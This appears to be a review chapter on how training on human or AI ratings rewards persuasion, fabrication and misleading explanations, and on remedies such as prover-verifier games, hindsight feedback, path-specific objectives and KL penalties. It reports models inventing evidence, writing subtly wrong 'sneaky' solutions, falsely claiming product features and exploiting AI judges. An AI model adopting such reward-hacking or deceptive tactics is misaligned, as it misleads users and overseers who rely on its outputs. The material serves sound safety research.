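A model that invents a confession may recognize that the confession isn't on the list, or it may have lost track of what the list contains. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To distinguish them, they collected 100 invented claims from each model at the start of training, at step 50 and at step 100, and each time asked the model whether the claims were true.

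They asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model got the case and the evidence list with no role to play. In the other, the judge interrupted the model's argument as prosecutor with a question it had to answer truthfully.

Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize as false, which fits their growing boldness. But as training went on, the models got worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications, and they made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication isn't deliberate.

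The direct version supports this conclusion better than the other one. A prosecutor model that tells the judge an invented claim is true may be confused, or may be lying again to protect its case. The instruction to answer truthfully doesn't tell us which, because the model was already ignoring an instruction to be honest.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to spot false claims while also rewarding them for persuasion. The models became almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as before. By the researchers' definition, inventing claims that a model can recognize as false is closer to deception than to hallucination. Confusion may therefore explain some fabrication in the original models, but removing it did little to change the behavior they had learned from the reward.

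### Guidance, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues first told the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and which were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. The reductions were larger when they also showed the models 614 example games in which the auditor had found nothing wrong. With examples written by the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45% and 16%.

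Reinforcement learning then undid most of this progress. In one game, the prosecutor's private reasoning included a list of the forbidden strategies and a promise to avoid false claims, but its argument then cited a threatening letter that didn't exist.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

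Suppose an honest argument raises a skeptical juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.7, and an invented confession would raise it to 0.95. Leaving aside the format score, the original reward is 0.6 for the honest argument and 0.85 for the confession. The penalty lowers the confession's reward to 0.55, so the honest argument scores higher. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps with the penalty, presumably measured from the start of each run. Both versions also received the written guidance.

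| Model | Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | −57% | +27% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | −72% | +31% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | −55% | +26% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | −61% | +49% |

Combining guidance, examples and penalties worked best for both models, giving them roughly the same balance of persuasiveness and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In the case of the stolen bag, a model trained this way used only the real evidence, and the juror's belief still reached 0.82 after two arguments. The models were somewhat less persuasive than under the original reward, which had increased the belief shift by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one. The examples had to come from a stronger model, because those the small models wrote themselves made almost no difference once training with penalties had begun.

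Penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced false or distorted claims. One possible reason is that the penalty is applied per strategy rather than per claim, so a model that has invented one claim isn't penalized further for inventing more. A penalty for each invented claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues didn't test one.

The penalty also depends on an auditor that has the complete evidence list, and the same auditor measured the improvement. A model could therefore have learned to use the strategies in ways the auditor misses instead of avoiding them. The human check is somewhat reassuring because it included games from models trained with penalties. But outside a courtroom game, a complete list of what a speaker may truthfully say rarely exists.

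### Whether simulated people are too easy to fool

Language models played all the users and jurors in these experiments, and real people might be harder to fool. A human juror, for example, would presumably have questioned the surveillance video. Some of the gullibility also came from the instructions. Wei and colleagues' juror had to treat revealed evidence as true, and Williams and colleagues told the susceptible raters what to like. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that some users reward harmful encouragement. They found that training produces models that detect such users and respond to them differently.

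*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for the objection. In the study, GPT-5 tried to persuade people, who gave their opinion after every message. About half of them barely changed their opinion. The others changed theirs considerably at first, then moved part of the way back.

The researchers then replaced the human listeners with language models. A language model grader scored how human the listeners' behavior seemed. Real people scored 80.0, ordinary simulated listeners 64.7, and a version that kept an explicit record of its beliefs 81.3. When a naive persuader made the case, the ordinary simulated listener moved toward the persuader's position by 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the version with explicit beliefs moved away by 0.069. Wei and colleagues used an ordinary simulated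 listener as their juror, although they instructed it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Simulated listeners also respond to different things than real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments of persuasive arguments with people's and found only slight agreement (0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion among real people, both in their own small sample and in 750 earlier debates. Invented experts and documents may therefore work better on a simulated juror than on a human one. But a model trained on real people might learn to exploit their emotions instead, so a more realistic audience could change the kind of manipulation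 without reducing it.

A broader comparison found that a model's rank on one simulated persuasion test predicts little about its rank on another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran 15 models through nine published tests, which ranged from convincing a simulated person to eat less meat to playing a con artist who asks for money. Seven models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.25, and it was zero among the five most advanced models.

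The choice of task affected the results more than the choice of simulated listener. When the researchers replaced the listener with a model from another company in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Results like these are therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of a single simulated person. They could still reflect weaknesses that all language models share, and the study included no human listeners. According to the study, earlier checks against people gave mixed results for tests that measure a change in belief.

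The comparison is therefore a good reason not to expect six inventions per game in other settings. It gives less reason to doubt that training increases fabrication, because it ranks different models, whereas Wei and colleagues compared the same model before and after training and found more fabrication in all three of their settings. The booking lie depends even less on the simulated user being gullible, since real users can't see a failed tool call either. The experiments by Jones and colleagues also showed that real people can be easy to fool.

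Dementaviciute and colleagues also found that many low scores came from models being unwilling to do the task. One test asks models to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. The most capable models may thus be able to mislead people far better than their scores suggest, but their safety training holds them back. A few rounds of training on ratings overrode that restraint in Llama-3-8B. Nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model.

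## Training written answers and explanations to be easy to check

The models in those experiments were rewarded for whatever a simulated user or juror came to believe. A developer could instead reward answers whose mistakes are easy to find. Researchers call such answers legible, the word roboticists use for motion that reveals a robot's goal. Legibility seems a safer target than approval, because people should reject a wrong answer if they can easily check it. But the developer then has to measure legibility, and text can look clear and well supported without being easy to check.

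### Checkable and convincing explanations

An explanation is convincing if it makes people more willing to accept an answer, and it makes the answer checkable if it leads people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both effects in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates AI answers to questions from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the questions themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each version of the study had 25 participants.

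| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, an argument for the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the paper calls such one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". The argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4. Arguments on both sides helped more. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 verdicts, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

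Participants more often said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer (last column), although they accepted more wrong answers with it. Training on those ratings would favor one-sided explanations.

Sources seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Training a model to avoid such contradictions would remove that clue, even if its answers became no more accurate.

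In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, whatever the model outputs. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates one. An organizer who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem. If the model selects which requirement to show, the chance may be zero.

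Some claims allow much stronger checks. A standard randomized test of a matrix multiplication catches a wrong result at least half the time, so five independent tests all miss it at most once in 32 cases. But each added test is another chance for human error. Someone who carries out each test correctly 98% of the time will complete all five correctly only about 90% of the time, and a mistake may lead them to reject a correct result. Zhang and colleagues assumed such error rates rather than measuring them in people, and for most written explanations the rates are unknown.

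### How a prover-verifier game works

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

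To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the misleading role (the researchers call it "sneaky") it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

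1. The researchers train a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers. In the first round, these solutions come from the untrained prover.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier, using a separate set of problems.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including wrong ones that convinced the verifier, to the examples for the next verifier.

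Both models then start again from their original state, so only the verifier's examples change from round to round.

The prover's reward for a solution depends on how the solution's score compares with the average score of other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The table shows how this rule works for a solution that scores 3 points above average and for one that scores below average.

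| Verifier's score | Final answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above average | Right | +3 | −3 |
| 3 above average | Wrong | −3 | +3 |
| Below average | Right or wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a very convincing mistake therefore costs more than an unconvincing one.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an ideal version of the game, the helpful prover ends up always giving correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). The proof assumes that the prover can learn any strategy and that both sides find their best one, so real training can only approximate this result.

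OpenAI gives an example of how the misleading prover adapts. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the misleading prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. All of its arithmetic was correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem.

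### What people could check

In the main human study, 75 people gave almost 16,000 verdicts on solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each. Nobody told them which verdicts were right. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, even though the trained prover solved many more problems.

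Training the model to write answers that are easy to check lost about half of the gain in correctness, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the original model trained this way solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers warn that fatigue or learning may have affected the results.

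This gap matters for safety because only the pilot tested whether people can catch a model that has learned to mislead them. The wrong solutions in the main study were mistakes that the prover made in its helpful role, so that study supports the narrower claim that people can catch a cooperative model's errors.

### Why the verifier has to keep changing

A verifier that never changes is a fixed proxy, and the prover can keep searching for its weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by assigning the prover no role and rewarding it only for the verifier's score, much as in RLHF. With enough training, the prover learned to write solutions that scored well but were mostly wrong. They stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20% and trained the next verifier on right and wrong solutions from that round.

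The collapse generally took longer in later rounds. With some of the larger verifiers, training eventually reached the 8,000-step limit without a collapse. So retraining made the score harder to exploit. People's accuracy on these solutions didn't change significantly, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

Retraining works here because the researchers have an answer key, so they can identify solutions that are convincing but wrong and teach the next verifier to reject them. If human verdicts replaced the key, the next verifier would learn the human judges' mistakes, as reward models do. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are hard to obtain. They suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to other problems, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

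The verifier's size also matters, and intermediate sizes gave the best results. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training compute, the game became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because its mistakes are easy to predict using such a similar model.

Under a different reward rule, the helpful and misleading provers developed distinct styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize which prover had written a solution instead of looking for mistakes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) later generalized the game to other forms of exchange between provers and verifiers, and tested them on checking computer code.

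### Avoiding the legibility tax

Kim and Lee separated solving a problem from explaining the solution. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even when it was wrong. This split also avoids the wider risk that rewarding visible reasoning for looking good can improve its appearance without improving the model's behavior.

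On grade-school math, the untrained model solved 9.6% of the problems and the trained solver 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game solved only 22.3%, while the solver and translator together solved 56.9%, so Kim and Lee's method almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from making answers easy to check. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not work on the problem before writing its proof. Their method still needs known answers to train the solver and the verifier.

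They also didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but that may not be enough to make them easy to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had AI raters judge answers with their explanations. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that are easy and hard to judge without an explanation. On grade-school math, rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in more formal language, or in simpler language lowered the score for all three models they tested.

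Adding new information worked better. For math, Zhu and colleagues compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out disagreements. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method didn't reliably help with factual questions, where a solution's claims can be consistent and still false. On those questions, raters did better when a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

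Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. The models became much more accurate, but the raters, which were language models, became no better at judging individual answers. In one model, training on preferences made errors harder to detect. When raters had accepted a wrong math answer without an explanation, seeing the explanation led them to the correct verdict 72% of the time before preference training and 60% afterwards. This is consistent with the rise in errors that Wen and colleagues reported, though their evaluators were human. Explanations made little difference in a study with 19 students, who were right 84% of the time without them and 81% with them.

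Existing reward models don't seem to correct the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution and measured how often they could finish it. Scores from three reward models were almost unrelated to how useful a solution was in this test, although a solution that helps a small model may not help a person.

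### Plausible explanations and AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI judges to evaluate answers and train other models, including in tasks that involve images. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., October 2026) tested 14 such judges on 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to confuse AI models. The judges saw each image with a proposed answer, which was wrong in 96 cases. The researchers changed only the explanation given for each answer.

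| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.7, 13.8 and 12.5 percentage points. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss most of the change.

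Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's tendency to accept answers from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations increased this tendency in 12 of the 14 judges, while average ability showed no clear change. The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose judgments hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. But explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions.

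Persuasive rhetoric didn't predict how much an argument lowered rejection of wrong answers. The researchers wrote arguments using 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how rhetorical each one was. Across the techniques, these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with the fall in rejections. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while packing in information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss much of the problem.

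Support for the specific answer seems to matter more. Generic text that only resembled an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Judges accepted wrong answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing generic text.

The judges may have been easier to sway because many of these questions were hard for them. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive arguments still lowered the judges' rejection rate for deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

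Visual aids can also mislead judges. On the second set of questions, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 57.5% of those shown with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the wrong answer, judges rejected 50.3%. Unlike the white lines that helped the robot hand's evaluators, the box only drew attention to that object.

### Judges that stand in for people

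If a developer rewards every answer that such a judge accepts, a model can get more reward by giving a plausible explanation for every answer, right or wrong. The harm is smaller if the judge only ranks answers against each other, because equally plausible explanations would raise all the scores and leave the ranking much the same. But a model in training can vary its explanations and keep the ones that work. The judges also disagreed about which persuasion techniques worked best, so a model trained against one judge could learn tricks specific to it. Cai and colleagues didn't train any models on these verdicts, so nobody has yet tested whether training with their judges has these effects.

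AI judges may also react to explanations more strongly than the people they replace. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human and 13,600 AI plausibility ratings for 200 answers to commonsense questions. Arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, but they shifted the AI ratings more. A model trained on AI ratings could therefore learn to justify its answers more than human ratings would reward.

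Kirchner and colleagues show that an AI judge can be a useful substitute for human judges, since solutions written for their small verifier also became easier for people to judge. But they had trained that verifier with an answer key and on wrong solutions written to fool it. A general-purpose model that is simply instructed to act as a judge does not get this training.

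## Ways to stop rewarding appearance

An agent's behavior affects the rater's belief, which affects the reward, and developers can intervene at either step. They can delay the rating until the rater has seen the consequences, calculate the reward as though the agent couldn't change the rater, or limit and correct the optimization. They can also leave the process unchanged and look for the tricks the agent learns in training.

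### Rating after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it is partly rating a prediction of how well it will work out. A shopper who gives a chatbot a good rating for recommending a television expects the television to be good, largely because of what the chatbot said. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by raising the shopper's expectations.

*RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, proposes showing raters a simulated outcome of each conversation before they rate it. A simulated user decides what to do after the conversation, and a world model, here a language model, predicts the consequences. Simulation avoids waiting for real outcomes or exposing people to bad ones.

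The world model's input doesn't include the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can change what the user buys but not the prediction of how well that purchase works out. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, even if they are inaccurate. This holds for any given purchase, but the chatbot still influences which purchase is evaluated. If the world model's predictions for a brand are too favorable, training can teach the chatbot to steer users toward that brand.

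In the main experiment, a small chatbot helped simulated shoppers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper who bought a product without a required feature got a true utility of −1, and one who bought nothing got 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B.

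| Feedback used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback led to near-perfect ratings but bad purchases. In one conversation, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, but none did. The weaker world model still prevented most of the damage.

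Liang and colleagues used a language model to supply all the ratings for training, then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
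| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. But the participants didn't spend their own money, and people who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a good product they had missed. A chatbot trained on such ratings might learn to discourage purchases, as the booking assistant in an earlier experiment learned to talk users out of their trips.

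The effects of training on shopping conversations also carried over to other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models recognize invented information, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback. Sycophancy, measured by how much answers shift with the user's preferences, changed less, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate feedback and 0.667 with hindsight feedback.

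### Harm that appears after the simulation ends

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the simulation gets longer. They assume that rewards have an upper and a lower limit, that each later step counts for less by a factor γ, and that the rater chooses between outcomes by the usual preference formula. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the difference in value between two outcomes is off by at most

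error = γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60 after 50 steps and takes about 755 steps to reach 0.05. The guarantee is therefore strong only when later events count for little or the simulation is very long.

Any harm that comes after step N falls within this error. If the simulation covers only the first month after a purchase, advice to buy a phone whose battery fails after a year would get full marks. Training could even favor that advice over advice with a small immediate drawback, because the rater sees the drawback but not the battery failure. A lower γ reduces the calculated error by giving later harm less weight, but the harm to the phone's owner stays the same.

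Longer simulations help only as far ahead as the world model can predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complex, multi-stage processes, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation. The method works better for purchases and bookings, where the important facts emerge quickly, than for career advice or therapy.

### Removing the incentive to change the person

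Hindsight also fails if the conversation changed the standards by which the person judges the outcome. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train an agent so that it gains nothing from such changes. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose.

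Their method starts from a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In the simplest case, an action affects the reward along two paths:

- action → ordinary facts → reward
- action → person's preferences → reward

An agent can have an incentive to control a person's preferences only if a path of arrows leads from its action through those preferences to the reward. The method removes the arrow from the action to the preferences when calculating the reward. The real action may still affect the person, but the calculation uses the preferences the person would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

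Suppose a recommender shows a user one item a day for two days and earns one point per click. The user has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a documentary and a 0.3 chance of clicking on a quiz, but seeing a quiz on the first day raises the chance for quizzes to 0.9 on the second. Two quizzes earn 1.2 points on average and two documentaries earn 1, so ordinary training favors changing the user's tastes toward quizzes. If the reward is instead calculated from the user's original tastes, two quizzes earn only 0.6, and the recommender shows documentaries.

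The resulting agent ignores opportunities to use the person, but it doesn't protect them either. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts by pushing a person off a path and into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent uses the free path.

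Side effects can also continue when the agent has no incentive to cause them. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in their preferences but didn't stop it, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the person is "stable", meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. The researchers say stability seems hard to prove.

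### What the person would have believed otherwise

To calculate the reward, developers need to know how the person would have changed without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations: simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or freezing preferences at their starting values. In the recommender example, if developers assume a friend would have introduced the user to quizzes anyway, the agent's best plan is to show a documentary on the first day and a quiz on the second. If they freeze the user's tastes instead, the best plan is to show two documentaries.

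Experiments can't settle which assumption is right. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, even randomized experiments don't determine the effect the method needs, so developers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

Ratings pose a more basic problem, because everything an agent does affects its reward only through the rater's beliefs. If the reward calculation holds all of those beliefs constant, good work gets no more reward than bad work. This happened to the agent that could score only by influencing another player's guess, which learned nothing once its training ignored that influence. Developers would have to let the rater's knowledge of the work change while holding their mood, loyalty and standards constant. But a clear explanation of a proof may change all of these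 at once.

### Preferences that the agent can change

Even if we could perfectly forecast how someone would have developed, we would still need to decide whose preferences an agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem by modeling a person whose way of evaluating actions can change over time, partly because of the agent.

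In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob values this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further theory at +100. If the objective scores each action by Bob's opinion at the time, the system loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on every later one, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. The researchers compare eight objectives that differ in whose opinion counts.

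| Whose opinion counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| The person at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping them develop better, and can still reward unwanted influence |
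| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF close to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. Hindsight feedback has the same weakness, because if Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, he would look back on the outcome and approve.

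They place path-specific objectives in the fourth row and give an example of how these can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never pursues it on his own, and being a poet wouldn't make him happy. He would keep this ambition without the AI, so an objective based on the preferences he would have without it rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry, after which he hates being a poet.

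Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. Short-term planning removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it encourages clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later. The last row of the table comes from the researchers' own proposal, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the only option this allows is to do nothing. Although these are toy examples, they show that each objective can fail. The paper assumes that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change, so better data wouldn't remove the need to choose between objectives.

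### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers who can't remove the incentive can limit how far training changes the model in response to it. RLHF usually subtracts from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. Like the trust region in robot motion, the penalty discourages large departures from the behavior that people originally judged, where the reward is most reliable.

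*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a penalty limits how much a model changes, but not in which direction. For example, if a model endorses a false belief half the time, raising that share to 70% incurs the same penalty as lowering it to 30%. The penalty keeps bad behavior rare only if it was rare at the start and the model stays close to its starting point.

The penalty also limits useful learning. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty keeps performance near that of the starting model, while a weak one lets the agent exploit the proxy. The right strength depends on errors in the reward that the developers haven't found yet.

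A KL penalty may not be enough when a judge occasionally gives huge overestimates. In experiments with such heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that under a KL penalty, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly discourage concentrating on a few outliers, kept the true reward and the proxy more closely aligned.

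In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty. They note that it slows training and that some developers have recently dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Their method instead penalizes how sharply the expected reward changes when training slightly adjusts the model. If true quality varies smoothly, a judge that scores one answer far above a nearly identical one must be wrong about at least one of them. A model that avoids such sharp changes should therefore encounter fewer of the judge's mistakes.

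In one run on grade-school math, steepness rose just as a small model began to exploit an AI judge, and the model's true performance collapsed. The new penalty prevented this and outperformed the KL penalty across the researchers' other language model experiments. But the proof assumes continuous actions, while word choices are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also don't show that the method avoids mistakes spread evenly over many similar answers. A preference for agreement may be such a mistake, since raters can like agreement in almost any wording.

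### Correcting the judge where training will exploit it

Developers can also spend a limited budget for expert labels on correcting the judge before training. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (October 2026) asked which outputs the experts should label. Developers often choose outputs from the current model. If the judge makes its worst mistakes on outputs that this model rarely produces, the labels will miss those mistakes, and training will then make those outputs common.

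The researchers prove a limit on how much developers lose by optimizing the corrected judge instead of the truth:

loss ≤ (β/2) · coverage factor · remaining error

As in the earlier formulas for RLHF, β is the optimization strength. The remaining error measures how much the corrected judge still differs from the truth on the kind of outputs the experts labeled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how likely an output could become after training and how likely it was to be selected for labeling. This factor is at least 100 if training could make some output 100 times as common as it was in that selection.

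Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. It selects each output in proportion to the highest probability that training could give it under any plausible correction of the judge. In practice, developers can train a trial model against the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from it, and keep each one with a probability that is higher for outputs the trial model rarely produces. The method assumes that the true scores lie within a set distance of the judge's scores, an assumption developers usually can't verify.

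The sycophancy test used 58 trivia questions, each with a user who leaned toward a wrong answer. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the user's. It also received a fact that supported the correct answer, so it was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user. The table shows the error rate after optimization, with no labels and with 64 labels chosen in two ways. A lower β means a stronger KL penalty.

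| β | No labels | Labels on the starting model's outputs | Labels on envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

A strong penalty kept the damage small, but even the strongest in the table let the error rate double. The penalty couldn't improve the model because the judge still favored the wrong answers. Correcting the judge can improve the model, given enough labels. With 256 labels at β = 4, envelope sampling reduced the error rate to 2.1%, below that of the starting model, while labeling the starting model's outputs left it above 33%. About 97% of the labels on the starting model's outputs went to correct answers, compared with half under envelope sampling.

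This was a favorable test. The researchers calculated the effect of training instead of carrying it out. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer, and the researchers measured errors on the same questions. With only 116 possible answers, 256 labels cover most of them. The result shows how quickly each method finds the judge's mistakes, but not whether the corrections carry over to new questions.

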